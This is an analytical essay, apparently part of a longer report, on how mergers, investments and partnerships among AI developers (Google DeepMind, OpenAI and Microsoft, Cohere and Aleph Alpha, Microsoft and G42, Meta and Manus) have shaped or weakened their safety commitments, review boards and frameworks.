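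The complaint continued in August 2025, when British lawmakers wrote to the company about "a troubling breach of trust with governments and the public". They objected that the card lacked substantive detail on outside testing and that Google would not confirm whether government bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute had taken part. Google DeepMind told Fortune (2025) that it stood by its reporting and was meeting its Seoul commitments. It also said that its models went through rigorous checks, including by the UK institute, "and Gemini 2.5 is no exception", which answered the question about the institute five months after the release. Labs without a large parent can also disclose late, as xAI had with Grok 4 that July.

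### Weapons and surveillance

Google adopted its best-known red line after protests from its own staff. In 2018 roughly 4,000 employees signed a petition against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract under which Google's AI analysed drone video, and several resigned. Google let the contract lapse. It then published AI principles that listed applications it would not pursue, including weapons whose main purpose was to injure people and surveillance "violating internationally accepted norms". Google also withdrew that year from bidding for a $10 billion contract, a decision Turner attributes to the principles.

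On February 4, 2025, Google removed both prohibitions, and Hassabis co-wrote the post announcing the change. Google's *Responsible AI* says the company reviews its policies consistently and updates them when necessary. Google's leaders defended the new approach at a staff meeting in January 2026, according to Claw Times. Tom Lue, DeepMind's vice president of global affairs, told employees that Google had a "robust process" for evaluating defence work, and that the main test was "whether the benefits substantially exceed the risks". Hassabis said he was "very comfortable" with this and that it was "incumbent on us to work with democratically elected governments".

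Hassabis has also told staff that the principles have not changed. Turner replies that weighing benefits against harms case by case is not a principle, because a principle is a commitment a company makes in advance so that it can't talk itself out of it later. He is right on this narrow point, since the 2018 text ruled out certain work whatever the benefits and the new text does not. Google may still refuse the same projects, but an employee can no longer cite a published rule that requires it to.

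Google did withdraw from at least one military project, telling the government on February 11, 2026, that it was leaving a Pentagon contest to develop drone swarms. It officially cited a lack of resources, but records seen by Bloomberg showed that the decision followed an internal ethics review, according to The Next Web. Two months later, Google reached a much broader agreement with the Pentagon, amending an existing contract to allow classified military use of its AI, as the company confirmed in Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026).

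The agreement permits "any lawful government purpose" and gives Google no right to "control or veto lawful government operational decision-making". It includes wording against domestic mass surveillance and against autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but without a veto, Google has little means of enforcing it. Google must also help adjust its safety settings and filters at the government's request, according to a news report reproduced in Techyes' *Google pentagon classified ai deal*. This provision affects the lab's safety practice as well as its choice of customers, because filters are among the safeguards a safety framework relies on.

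More than 600 employees had asked Pichai to reject all classified work, arguing that harmful uses might otherwise occur "without our knowledge or the power to stop them". According to the Washington Examiner's *Google agrees to deal with Pentagon for AI usage in classified projects* (2026), Google replied that offering its commercial models on standard industry terms was a responsible way to support national security. It listed logistics, cybersecurity and the defence of infrastructure among the uses, and said it remained committed to the consensus against mass surveillance and autonomous weapons without human oversight.

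The drone decision is good evidence that Google's ethics review can stop a project. Turner concedes this but argues that the newer contract makes such a review much less useful. Reviewers could see that a drone-swarm contest was about weapons. The newer contract lets the military use Gemini for any lawful purpose, and nobody at Google has to learn what those uses are, so there may be nothing to review.

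Turner had tried to give the lab a formal role before Google signed, with a 25-page proposal for a seven-seat review body. Two seats would go to Google's cloud business, which sells to the government. The body could delay a contract by no more than ten days, and Google's leaders could overrule it if they disclosed the decision in a yearly report to AI staff. On April 1 Turner sent the proposal to Hassabis, who told him to have two senior policy people evaluate it. Google signed on April 27. It might have had good reasons to reject the plan, and the Pentagon might have refused it anyway, but by Turner's account the lab never did the evaluation its own chief executive had asked for.

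### Staff protests and a new chain of command

Some of DeepMind's London staff began a union drive in May 2026. Google declined to recognise a union voluntarily and offered talks through a conciliation service (Nolan, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*, 2026). On November 12, two unions applied to the UK's Central Arbitration Committee for a ballot of roughly 1,000 staff. Google told WIRED that it respected employees' right to choose and had "acted in good faith from the outset" (Bot Mutiny, *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot*, 2026).

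Others left, including Sofia Liguori, a research engineer who resigned over military contracts in October, according to Biddle (2026) in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract*. IBTimes UK's *'Incredibly Ashamed'* reported that she had complained in the spring that the company answered workers' concerns by encouraging them to trust its leaders. The BBC spoke to several DeepMind workers who had resigned or were leaving, as quoted in Slashdot's *Google Staff Resign In Backlash Over Its AI Contracts With Military* (2026). Such departures may change a safety culture even if the company replaces everyone who leaves, because the people most willing to object are leaving.

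Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of the lab on August 5, 2026, and became its chairman. Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026) reports that Koray Kavukcuoglu, the lab's chief technology officer, took over as a senior vice president reporting to Pichai. Google did not appoint a new DeepMind chief executive. Dean left the same day to start his own company, with Google as an investor. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters in California, and one called the change a "small step, but gradually continuing the trend". Google disputed this, saying that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and research autonomy, and that Hassabis and much of the leadership would stay in London.

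### Spread or erosion

On a favourable reading, Google bought a small lab that worried about AI and ended up adopting many of its practices. DeepMind's founder ran Google's combined AI research for three years. DeepMind's framework became part of Google's risk process, and its head of responsibility helps present Google's safety report. An independent DeepMind might have written a stricter framework, but that framework would have applied to fewer models and far fewer users.

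The argument that safety eroded at DeepMind rests mainly on outcomes its founders wanted to prevent. Google rejected their bid for legal independence. It now supplies the military under a contract with no veto, despite its reported 2014 promise, and Hassabis no longer runs the lab day to day. Even a signed condition of sale would have helped only if someone could enforce it, and no one outside Google is known to have had that power.

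The owner's commercial interests explain only part of this. OpenAI and xAI, which Google did not own, accepted similar terms from the Pentagon. The government had also shown that refusal could have consequences when it designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Hassabis helped write the 2025 change and defended it to his staff, so he was not simply overruled. The 2018 prohibitions were Google's own, won by employees across the company, so when Google removed them, it abandoned its own red line as well as the lab's hopes.

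Each reading fits a different part of the lab's safety practice. Tests, thresholds and model reports spread through Google, where they help the company sell its models and satisfy regulators. The promises to refuse certain work, which could lose Google customers, did not last. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms suggests that a lab that signs its own contracts can keep such a promise if its leaders are willing to accept the consequences. Whatever DeepMind's leaders believed, they could not have made that choice alone after 2014.

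Some of the lab's staff are now seeking a smaller version of what the founders wanted. According to *DeepMind Employees Have Leverage* (Steinhorn, 2026), the union's organisers want employees to be able to refuse work on certain projects for ethical reasons. That would protect the person who refuses, but Google could still give the work to someone else.

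## OpenAI's shared safety board with Microsoft and its pledge to assist a rival

DeepMind's founders wanted a board that could overrule Google but never got one. OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint board to review models before release, although neither company had bought the other. OpenAI had also promised in 2018 that if a rival was about to build AGI safely, it would stop competing with that rival and help it instead. In 2023, OpenAI's directors asked Anthropic, a rival of that kind, about a merger.

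### The Deployment Safety Board

Microsoft has been OpenAI's partner and investor since 2019. It supplies computing power and builds OpenAI's models into products such as Bing search. The companies established the processes of their joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021, according to the safety policies Microsoft prepared for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. A model that reached an agreed capability threshold needed a review before its first release or later use in products.

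For each review, staff from the two companies wrote up how they had identified, measured and managed the model's risks. This work included adversarial testing and, where staff thought it appropriate, outside evaluations. The board reviewed several models, including GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023. Microsoft then did its own review of the finished product, to which it could add filters and other limits.

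Microsoft did not name the board's members, so it is unclear how many each company appointed or what happened when they disagreed. On paper, the arrangement resembles what Nahavandi and Malekzadeh call integration, because each company kept its own methods and brought the results to the shared board.

### The test in India

In 2022 Microsoft tested a new version of Bing in India that some OpenAI employees believed contained GPT-4, which had not yet been released. Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, told the New York Times that Microsoft had not obtained the safety board's approval (Roose 2024). He said the board learned of the test from reports that Bing was acting strangely towards users, and then did nothing to stop a wider release.

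Microsoft at first denied this, with its spokesman, Frank Shaw, saying the Indian tests had used no OpenAI models. After the article appeared, Microsoft reversed itself. Shaw said Bing had run "a small flight", meaning a limited trial, that mixed in results from an early version of what became GPT-4. The safety board had not reviewed the trial beforehand but approved it later. A syndicated copy of the article in the NZ Herald has only the denial.

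Shaw also said that "a predecessor" of the safety board had approved Microsoft's first GPT-4 release in early 2023. That is hard to reconcile with Microsoft's earlier statement to the British government that the joint board's processes dated from 2021. OpenAI's directors seem to have known even less about the test. Sam Altman, the chief executive, reportedly did not mention it to them, and one director, Tasha McCauley, heard about it from an employee.

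The board could review only what somebody submitted to it. Microsoft already had the model and the users, so it could start the test without asking. Once the board found out, it could object, but OpenAI depended on Microsoft for money and computers. The board may have approved the test later because it reviewed it and found it harmless, which is plausible for such a small test. But a partner that expects approval afterwards has little reason to ask first. The rule would have been much harder to ignore if neither company could put a new model on public servers without a technical sign-off from both.

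There is also evidence that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, misinformed colleagues about safety approvals. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, a summary of reporting by Keach Hagey of the Wall Street Journal, says that in the winter of 2022 Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4. Helen Toner, another director, later learned that it had approved only one. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reports that Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, testified in 2026 that Altman had wrongly told her the company's lawyers had cleared a model to skip the safety board. The model was GPT-4 Turbo, according to Big Technology's *Satya, Sam To Take The Stand This Week*. OpenAI has played the matter down.

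Kokotajlo thought that OpenAI's safety procedures, including the joint board, rarely slowed anything down. The GPT-4 enhancements are slight evidence against his view, because the board did not simply approve all three. Even so, its decisions mattered only if the two companies' leaders reported them accurately.

### What the newer agreements changed

Under the original partnership, Microsoft would have lost its exclusive rights once OpenAI achieved AGI. OpenAI (2025) announced that the two companies had signed a new agreement on October 28, 2025, and that Microsoft supported its conversion into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. TechRadar reported that OpenAI could no longer declare AGI without verification by an independent panel of experts.

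Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until the panel verified AGI or until 2030, whichever came first, according to Lockwood's summary of the terms. Microsoft also gained the right to pursue AGI alone or with other partners. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before AGI was declared, compute thresholds would apply, but PPC Land notes that these were far above what the leading models of the time had needed.

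In February 2026 the companies said the definition of AGI and the process for confirming it were unchanged. Two months later they amended the agreement again. Microsoft keeps its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but the licence is no longer exclusive, and OpenAI can now sell its products through any cloud provider. *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft* reports that OpenAI's payments to Microsoft stay at 20 percent of revenue until 2030, up to a cap and "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". The software developer Willison (2026) took that phrase to mean that the AGI clause was dead. If he is right, the panel may have little left to decide.

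The panel would have settled what the companies owed each other and had no say over whether to release a model, so it was not a safety body. Still, the partners agreed to let an outside panel decide a question worth billions of dollars to them, while they had left the safety of a release to the Deployment Safety Board, a joint board of their own.

It is unclear whether any joint safety review still exists. In a February 2025 account of its safety commitments, OpenAI (2025) described two bodies that belong to it alone, a Safety Advisory Group that makes recommendations to its leaders and a board committee that oversees major releases. The reported terms of the two later agreements concern licences, payments and cloud services. A joint board would now cover less, because OpenAI can reach customers through Microsoft's competitors and Microsoft can build advanced models without OpenAI.

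### The promise to stop and assist

In its 2018 Charter, a statement of principles, OpenAI worried that the last stage of AGI development would become a race with no time for safety precautions. It pledged that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

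Almost every term in the promise is open to dispute. OpenAI did not say whose values the project had to share, or what would show that a rival was safety-conscious. Two labs that distrust each other could each decide that the other does not qualify. "Assisting" might mean anything from sharing safety research to handing over staff and computers. The rival would also have to want the help.

The two-year trigger is less exact than it looks, because someone has to estimate the odds. Kokotajlo once predicted that AGI might arrive in 2050. By 2024 he saw a 50 percent chance that it would arrive by 2027. In 2025, that same estimate would have nearly met the trigger. An executive who didn't want to stop competing could easily find a forecaster who predicted a later date.

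OpenAI's first deal with Microsoft weakened the promise a year after OpenAI made it. Amodei, who worked at OpenAI until 2020, had pressed for the clause, and keeping it was his top safety demand in the 2019 negotiations. According to Tech Brew's summary of his notes, he found as the deal closed that Microsoft had gained a veto over any merger with a rival. OpenAI could presumably still have stopped competing or lent a rival its researchers, but a merger, the fullest form of assistance, now needed the consent of Microsoft, an investor that made money from OpenAI's products.

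The promise still appears to be formally in force. Not For Private Gain, a campaign group that has tracked OpenAI's restructuring, lists it as having survived the 2025 changes along with the rest of the Charter. But OpenAI did not mention stepping aside for another project in the new principles it published in April 2026 (Euronews, 2026), and insiders told reporters that the Charter no longer guides the company's behaviour. OpenAI has not publicly said which rivals, if any, would qualify today, so outsiders cannot tell whether it is keeping the promise.

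### The approach to Anthropic

OpenAI's board fired Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been "consistently candid" with it. He was back four days later, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving, as Stokel-Walker (2026) recounts in *As Anthropic Goes Public*. During those four days, the board approached Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Palazzolo reported at the time, in *Anthropic Goes It Alone*, that the directors had brought up a merger while trying to persuade Amodei to replace Altman.

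Sworn testimony has since confirmed the approach. Ilya Sutskever, who was OpenAI's chief scientist and had voted as a director to fire Altman, said in a deposition that Anthropic had initially expressed "excitement", according to Drew's *An OpenAI Founder Discusses Anthropic Merger Talks, Internal Beefs in Deposition*. In May 2026 he confirmed in court that the remaining directors had met Anthropic about a merger proposal, The Star's *Ex-OpenAI exec Sutskever says he spent a year gathering proof* (2026) reports. Toner testified that she had thought the merger "an option worth considering among our set of difficult options", according to Field and Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for The Verge. The testimony came in Musk's lawsuit over OpenAI's move away from its nonprofit form, which OpenAI won.

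The reasons for the failure are less well documented. Sutskever was almost alone on the board in opposing the merger, and unspecified "practical barriers" ended the talks, according to GMT8 Press' *OpenAI reportedly discussed merging with Anthropic after firing Ultraman* (2025), a short item whose title garbles Altman's name. The staff revolt was probably decisive anyway. Most of OpenAI's employees threatened to leave with Altman, and Microsoft had offered to hire them. The directors could legally negotiate a merger, but they might soon have had few researchers left to bring to it.

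A merger would have immediately raised the question of whether Anthropic's commitment to pause if its protections fell short now covered GPT-4, which millions of people were already using. Anthropic had made that commitment in the safety framework it published two months earlier, while OpenAI was still drafting its own framework. Microsoft might also have gained a say over the release of Anthropic's Claude models if the Deployment Safety Board had kept its role. If the board had lost that role, Microsoft would still have had a licence to OpenAI's technology, with one fewer check on how it used the technology.

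The staff would have been even harder to combine. Anthropic's founders had left OpenAI, and one of them would have returned to run it against the wishes of most of its employees. In Nahavandi and Malekzadeh's terms, this suggests separation, but the employees could also have left for Microsoft. Its chief executive, Satya Nadella, testified that he had wanted Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to join so that they would not start a new competitor. A merger meant to put OpenAI under more cautious leadership could therefore have sent much of its staff to a developer outside that leadership's control.

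### Would merging slow the race?

The case for merging starts from the concern in the Charter that a race could leave too little time for safety precautions. Suppose a lab finds a dangerous weakness that would take three months to fix, and its closest rival is two months behind. If the lab fixes the weakness, it loses its lead. If the two labs merge, and the next developer is eight months behind, the merged company can take the three months and still be first. It could also have both safety teams work on the problem.

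This argument has some historical support. The generative AI boom might not have arrived so quickly without the rivalry between OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Reuters' *Anthropic v. OpenAI* (2026). A group of OpenAI's leaders left and founded Anthropic, which added a competitor to the race.

Antitrust law provides a second, less obvious argument. Yildirim (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google Join Forces for Safety as Antitrust Concerns Mount*, reported that in September 2026 Amodei called on the industry to slow down and asked the US government to "mediate or at least enable" cooperation on safety. OpenAI then disclosed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind on safety for several weeks. Within days, four consumers sued the three companies and SpaceXAI, alleging an illegal agreement to slow AI. They based their complaint on the companies' public statements, according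 to Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*. The Sherman Act forbids competitors to conspire to restrain trade, but a single company cannot conspire with itself. A merged lab could therefore slow down whenever it liked, if regulators had allowed the merger.

The racing argument for merging is weaker when the next competitor is close behind. If a third developer is also two months behind, merging the first two gains no time. Even a merger of all four American developers named in the lawsuit would leave out the Chinese labs. Developers can also slow down without merging, as Anthropic did when it paused releases, though they can keep working on new models during such a pause.

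The most serious objection is the concentration of power. OpenAI's 2026 principles opposed concentrating power in a few companies, according to heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026), and Altman wrote that he wanted "no one to have the ring". That is difficult to reconcile with helping a single project to reach AGI first. A merged lab would also need someone able to restrain its leaders, and the events of November 2023 suggest that this is hard. OpenAI's directors had the formal power to remove the chief executive and used it, but he was back within a week. At Anthropic, an independent trust can appoint most of the directors, while the founders hold 50.1 percent of the vote on general shareholder matters. Stokel-Walker asks who in such a company gets to say no, a question that would matter more if there were no comparable lab to act as a counterweight.

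A merged lab would also be a single point of failure. If it used one set of tests, a flaw in a test could leave the same dangerous ability undetected in every model it made, and a thief who got past its security could take the work of both former companies. Keeping two sets of tests would reduce the first danger, but only while managers were willing to fund what looked like duplication.

Independent labs can also check and embarrass each other. Critics of Google's late report on Gemini 2.5 Pro could compare it with competitors' system cards. OpenAI and Anthropic have tested each other's models, and The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI* describes talks about doing so again. After a merger, the same people might run the same tests, but they would report to the executive who wanted to release the model.

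Each merger between leading developers would also leave safety researchers with one fewer lab to move to when they lose an argument with their employer. Amodei and his colleagues were able to leave OpenAI and build a lab with different rules. Kokotajlo was prepared to give up equity worth about $1.7 million when he refused to sign OpenAI's agreement not to criticise the company.

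## Two deals across borders, Cohere with Aleph Alpha and Microsoft with G42

OpenAI and Anthropic would have merged under one country's laws, but these two deals each involved two governments. When Canada's Cohere and Germany's Aleph Alpha agreed to combine in 2026, ministers from both countries promoted the deal, and Germany now plans to take a tiny stake in the combined company. Microsoft's 2024 investment in G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi, came with an agreement on G42's conduct that the American and Emirati governments both backed. A government can demand conditions that an ordinary shareholder cannot, including on safety testing, but none of the conditions Germany has described for Cohere concerns testing.

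### How Cohere and Aleph Alpha came together

Cohere, a Toronto company founded in 2019, sells language models to businesses and public bodies rather than to consumers. Its chief executive, Aidan Gomez, co-wrote the paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Cohere has struggled to keep pace with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to *Cohere’s European push highlights the rise of AI’s middle powers* (Goldman, 2026). Aleph Alpha, a Heidelberg company also founded in 2019, set out to build its own large models, then turned to helping companies and government offices use AI from any developer, according to The Next Web's *Cohere and Aleph Alpha announce merger in Berlin*. It still develops small, specialised models.

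Cohere and Aleph Alpha both market "sovereign" AI, which customers can run without depending on American or Chinese suppliers. Their governments want this independence too. On February 14, 2026, Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, and Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, signed a declaration on AI and launched an alliance on advanced technology (Government of Canada, *Canada and Germany sign AI joint declaration and launch Sovereign Technology Alliance*, 2026). On April 24, with both ministers present in Berlin, the companies announced their plan to merge.

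Cohere's shareholders were to receive about 90 percent of the combined company and Aleph Alpha's about 10 percent. The German newspaper Handelsblatt valued the combined company at roughly $20 billion. With that split, the deal looks more like an acquisition than a merger. *Cohere reaches terms with German peer Aleph Alpha* (Riehl, 2026) reports that a person familiar with the deal said Cohere was simply buying the smaller company. Cohere's safety practices will therefore probably prevail unless somebody negotiates otherwise.

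The Schwarz Group, the German retailer that owns Lidl and Kaufland, is both an investor and a supplier in the deal. It already held shares in Aleph Alpha. In the joint announcement, Schwarz Digits' *Cohere and Aleph Alpha to Form Global AI Powerhouse* (2026), it committed €500 million to Cohere's next funding round. The combined company will also offer its products on STACKIT, the group's cloud service. Rhein-Zeitung's *Schwarz-Gruppe investiert groß in KI-Start-up Cohere* (2026) reported the investment on October 29. An investor that also supplies the computers could ask hard questions about safety, but it has an equally strong interest in getting products to customers quickly.

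The companies signed a definitive agreement on September 16. In April they had said the headquarters would stay in Toronto, but they now planned headquarters in both Toronto and Berlin, with a research centre in Heidelberg. Cohere expects to employ more than 1,000 people after the deal. Ilhan Scheer, Aleph Alpha's co-chief executive, is to become chief operating officer, and Samuel Weinbach, one of its founders, is to become chief research officer. Aleph Alpha has so secured more influence over management than a tenth of the shares would suggest.

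The deal still needed regulators' approval, and the companies expected to close it before the end of 2026. It had not closed by October 5, according to *PwC and Cohere form an enterprise AI alliance, launching first in Canada* (Stan, 2026). It was probably still pending on November 26, when a German news report described the merger as agreed but did not mention a closing.

### What the governments asked for

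In November, Knauth (2026) reported from agency material, in *Bund beteiligt sich mit einem Euro an KI-Firma Cohere*, that Germany plans to buy a stake in Cohere for one euro, with extensive special rights attached. A digital ministry spokesman said the government would receive concrete guarantees on governance to protect Germany's digital sovereignty. Cohere promises to help make Germany more competitive in AI and to secure jobs, research and investment there. The government is also considering a larger stake.

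In September Cohere (2026) had advertised "unique governance safeguards tied to digital sovereignty", which may refer to the same guarantees. The full terms could include something on safety, but the ministry chose to describe jobs, research and investment, the promises that German voters will notice if Cohere breaks them.

Canada supports the company mainly as a customer and perhaps as a source of funding. Solomon said in Berlin that Canada looks after its champions, for example with government contracts, according to heise online's *Oh, How Nice It Is With Canada*. A consortium backed by the Canadian government could invest up to $3 billion, according to a Globe and Mail report cited in Deutscher's (2026) *Cohere and Aleph Alpha agree to merge in reported $20B deal*.

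Both governments therefore have reasons to want Cohere to grow fast. Germany is set to be a major customer as well as a shareholder. In Bundesregierung's *Zwischenbilanz des BMDS nach einem Jahr* (2026), published two weeks after the announcement, the digital ministry presented the deal as proof of its policy's success. A government in that position may still supervise the company strictly, but it would be embarrassed if it had to announce that its national champion had released a dangerous model.

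### Cohere's safety framework

Cohere promised at the Seoul summit to write a safety framework, and the result, the *Secure AI Frontier Model Framework*, is one of the twelve that METR compared. Unlike the five American developers' frameworks, it sets no capability thresholds for weapons, hacking or loss of control. It concentrates on risks that are "known, measurable, or observable today" and judges them by where a customer uses the model. Four of its examples show how this works.

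| Possible harm | Example of use | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination | Summarising CVs for hiring managers | High | High |
| Insecure code | Writing code for a company's developers | Medium to high | Medium to high |
| Child sexual abuse material | Misuse of a writing assistant | Low | Very high |
| Malware | Misuse of a model to write harmful code | Low | High to very high |

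The two low ratings depend on who the customer is. Cohere reasons that employers usually control what staff may do with company tools, and acknowledges that a consumer chatbot would have a different risk profile.

Cohere defends leaving out catastrophic risks by arguing that research on them is immature. It says that studies of biological weapons often look only at access to information, without considering the other steps an attacker would need to take or comparing a language model with an internet search. This objection was reasonable when Cohere wrote it. For a company whose customers screen job applicants, a test for discrimination may also prevent more harm than a test for novel pathogens.

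The objection is now weaker for hacking. Since OpenAI gave Astra its Critical rating, hacking ability has met Cohere's own standard of a risk that people can measure today. Cohere's models may be far from that level, but the two companies wrote in April that the merger should speed up their development of "next-generation frontier models". If they build such models, they will need the thresholds that Cohere left out.

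Relying on the customer's controls is also a problem because Cohere's main language models, the Command series, are open-source, as Deutscher notes. Someone can download one and use it to write malware without an employer monitoring them.

Cohere's test for releasing a model, which it calls its bright line, is that the model shows "no significant regressions" compared with versions already launched. This stops a new model from being noticeably less safe than the old one on the tests Cohere runs, and a product team can't easily dismiss a bad score. But the test only compares a model with earlier versions, so a model that became much better at hacking could still pass if it refused just as many harmful requests as before. Small losses could also add up. If each release refused half a percentage point fewer harmful requests than the last, and Cohere treated that as insignificant, the refusal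 rate could fall by five points over ten releases.

The merger makes this rule harder to apply, because Cohere has never launched an earlier version of an Aleph Alpha model. Someone will have to decide whether a new Aleph Alpha model must match Cohere's last release, Aleph Alpha's last release, or whichever did better on each test. A successor that combines work from both companies would raise the same question.

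It may not be obvious who that person is. Under the framework, Cohere's chief executive delegates to the chief scientist the final decision on whether a model is ready. Weinbach will join as chief research officer, a post with a similar title and possibly overlapping duties. The companies could leave the decision with the chief scientist, transfer it to Weinbach or require both to agree. Any of these arrangements would work if the companies choose one before the first disputed launch.

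### What Aleph Alpha brings

Much less is on record about Aleph Alpha. It did not sign the Seoul commitments, and METR's comparison includes no framework from it. According to Deutscher, its engineers build custom benchmarks to check that its models work as intended. It has also published research on reducing false answers from systems that look up documents. This work is useful for a supplier to government offices, where a wrong answer about a benefit claim can do real damage, but it is different from testing for dangerous abilities.

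Neither company appears to have announced how the two will combine their safety practices. Their April announcement covered financing, cloud services, target industries and computing power, but not a common safety framework, shared tests or who would approve a model's release. Riehl's account of the September terms covers offices, jobs and management, but doesn't mention safety practices.

This silence may have an innocent explanation. Competition law limits how closely two companies can cooperate before a deal closes. Cohere may also plan to extend its framework to everyone, or be working on the question privately. But by September the companies had settled which cities would have headquarters and who would hold two senior posts. They could also have named a person responsible for safety without exchanging commercial secrets.

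The most likely outcome on paper seems to be what Nahavandi and Malekzadeh call assimilation, with Aleph Alpha's staff adopting Cohere's rules. But they may have good reason to resist. They know their public-sector customers, and those customers are much of what Cohere is paying for. If Cohere replaced Aleph Alpha's custom tests with a standard set, it could lose checks that German government offices had relied on.

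### One standard or several

The companies promise customers that they can govern AI "according to local laws, cultural contexts, and institutional requirements", so local variation is part of what they sell. Some of it is unavoidable because the EU's AI Act applies to what Cohere sells in Germany, wherever its engineers work.

Customers' safety concerns differ as much as countries' do. A bank deciding who gets a loan worries about discrimination, leaks of customer data and whether it can explain a decision to its regulator. The Royal Bank of Canada is already a Cohere customer. Cohere also has a preliminary agreement with the Swedish arms maker Saab to develop AI for GlobalEye, a surveillance aircraft. A defence buyer asks about reliability under attack, secrecy and who is responsible for a decision that kills someone. A military analyst also needs a model that will discuss weapons and read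 reports of violence, which a bank might reasonably want its own model to refuse.

In Cohere's view, whether a model is acceptable must depend partly on the customer. It handles some of these differences with settings. Its "strict" mode blocks profanity, explicit content and violence, while a "contextual" mode allows more, for example for a teacher or journalist covering a violent event. Cohere also helps customers run extra tests before they launch a product.

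Cohere often cannot see how its models are used, because many customers run them on their own computers, where the company has no access to their data. Cohere can look for abuse and close accounts on its own service, but in a private installation it can only make sure that customers understand they are responsible for monitoring. A defence ministry will probably insist on a private installation, so Cohere would have the least information about some of the most dangerous uses.

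One alternative is to apply the strictest rule everywhere. A fairly small company could then run one set of tests thoroughly instead of four badly, and managers could not move a launch to the office with the easiest rule. Outsiders would need to check only one promise, and staff in Toronto and Berlin would not have to ask which rulebook applied when they found a problem.

But it is often unclear which rule is strictest. A bank may demand that its supplier never see an employee's questions, while a safety team may want to keep those questions so that it can catch someone asking for malware. Cohere cannot fully meet both of these strict demands. Refusing more is not always safer either, and Cohere treats excessive refusal as a possible harm. Its example is a model that more often declines to summarise CVs written in languages other than English.

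Europe may soon add a rule that companies cannot meet by adopting a single global standard. The planned Cloud and AI Development Act sets out four levels of sovereignty for sensitive public work in areas such as health, finance and the courts. As Stan describes it, the highest level requires EU ownership and control, staff who are EU nationals, and independence from the law of any country outside the EU. A company 90 percent owned by Cohere's existing investors may not qualify.

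If it did qualify, the staffing rule could divide its safety team. Suppose an engineer in Toronto finds a way around the model's safeguards and wants to know whether anyone has used that method at a German court. She might not be allowed to look. Someone in Germany would need the access, skill and authority to investigate, and to switch the system off without waiting for colleagues in Toronto. That would cost more, but it would also give the company a second group able to notice mistakes.

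The case for a single rule is strongest for dangerous abilities. A model that can help a novice make a pathogen can do so in either country, and a thief can run stolen weights anywhere. Capability thresholds and security for the weights should therefore be the same throughout the company, set at the stricter partner's level. It makes much more sense to vary content settings, data storage and tests of a particular use. Cohere's framework sets a common minimum with its rule against regressions, but it gives great weight to the customer's situation and has no capability thresholds, which the merger would be a good time to add.

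### Microsoft and G42

The G42 deal was harder politically. G42's chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is the Emirati national security adviser, and American politicians worried about the company's ties to China. In April 2024 Microsoft announced that it would invest $1.5 billion in G42 for a minority stake. Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, joined G42's board, and G42 agreed to run its AI applications on Microsoft's cloud.

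Microsoft and G42 also signed what they called a first-of-its-kind assurance agreement, developed with the U.S. and UAE governments. It binds both companies to standards for developing and using AI securely and responsibly. The U.S. government wanted above all to keep advanced chips and model weights from reaching China, so the agreement is more about access to the technology than about model capabilities.

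G42 published its own Frontier AI Safety Framework in February 2025. It set thresholds for biological threats and offensive hacking, with stronger protections as a model's abilities grow. As written, it is closer to the American developers' approach than Cohere's framework is. G42 had promised a framework at the Seoul summit, a month after Microsoft's investment, so it was committed to publishing one regardless of Microsoft's influence. Microsoft's framework, published the same month as G42's, also tracks advanced autonomy, so a model that could act for long periods without supervision might trigger a review at Microsoft but not at G42.

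Compliance is difficult to judge from outside, partly because the companies did not publish the text of the assurance agreement when they announced it. Smith's board seat lets him ask questions and see the information directors receive, but it does not give Microsoft's engineers a way to test every G42 model. A reviewer can miss anything a partner does not submit, as OpenAI's joint board with Microsoft did with the secret trial of GPT-4 in India.

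Smith told Reuters in 2024 that if Microsoft discovered a breach, it could seek financial penalties through arbitration in London, so it would not have to sue a powerful Emirati company in Emirati courts. The American government has more leverage, since G42 depends on advanced American chips and Washington can refuse to license their export. Both penalties are serious, but they work only after someone has noticed a problem. G42's framework provides for an outside review every year, which could help if the reviewers examine the tests as well as the document.

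In the Cohere deal, Wildberger called Canada "more than a partner" and a friend, and Germany asked for jobs and investment. In the Microsoft deal, the United States distrusted G42's connections and got a binding agreement on security and responsible use. Trust between governments may make a merger easier to approve but give them less reason to ask how the new company will test its models.

### Meta and Manus

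A government can also stop a deal. In December 2025 Meta agreed to buy Manus, whose AI agent carries out tasks such as research and programming with little supervision. Manus had moved to Singapore, but its Chinese founders had started the business in China. The Chinese government reviewed the purchase under its rules on technology exports and foreign investment, then prohibited it and ordered the companies to undo it.

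China objected to losing the technology, and there is no sign that it was concerned about Meta's safety framework. The Netherlands acted on a similar worry in May 2026, when it blocked the American company Kyndryl from buying Solvinity, which runs the cloud systems behind the country's digital identity service. These governments could have asked any safety question, but they used their power to decide who could own each company.

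An order to undo a deal can create a safety problem. By the time the order arrives, the buyer may have copied the model, changed its safeguards and moved the people who understood them to other work. Returning the shares does not bring that team back together, so the separated company may have to release its next model without that team.

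## Who is bound by a safety commitment after a deal

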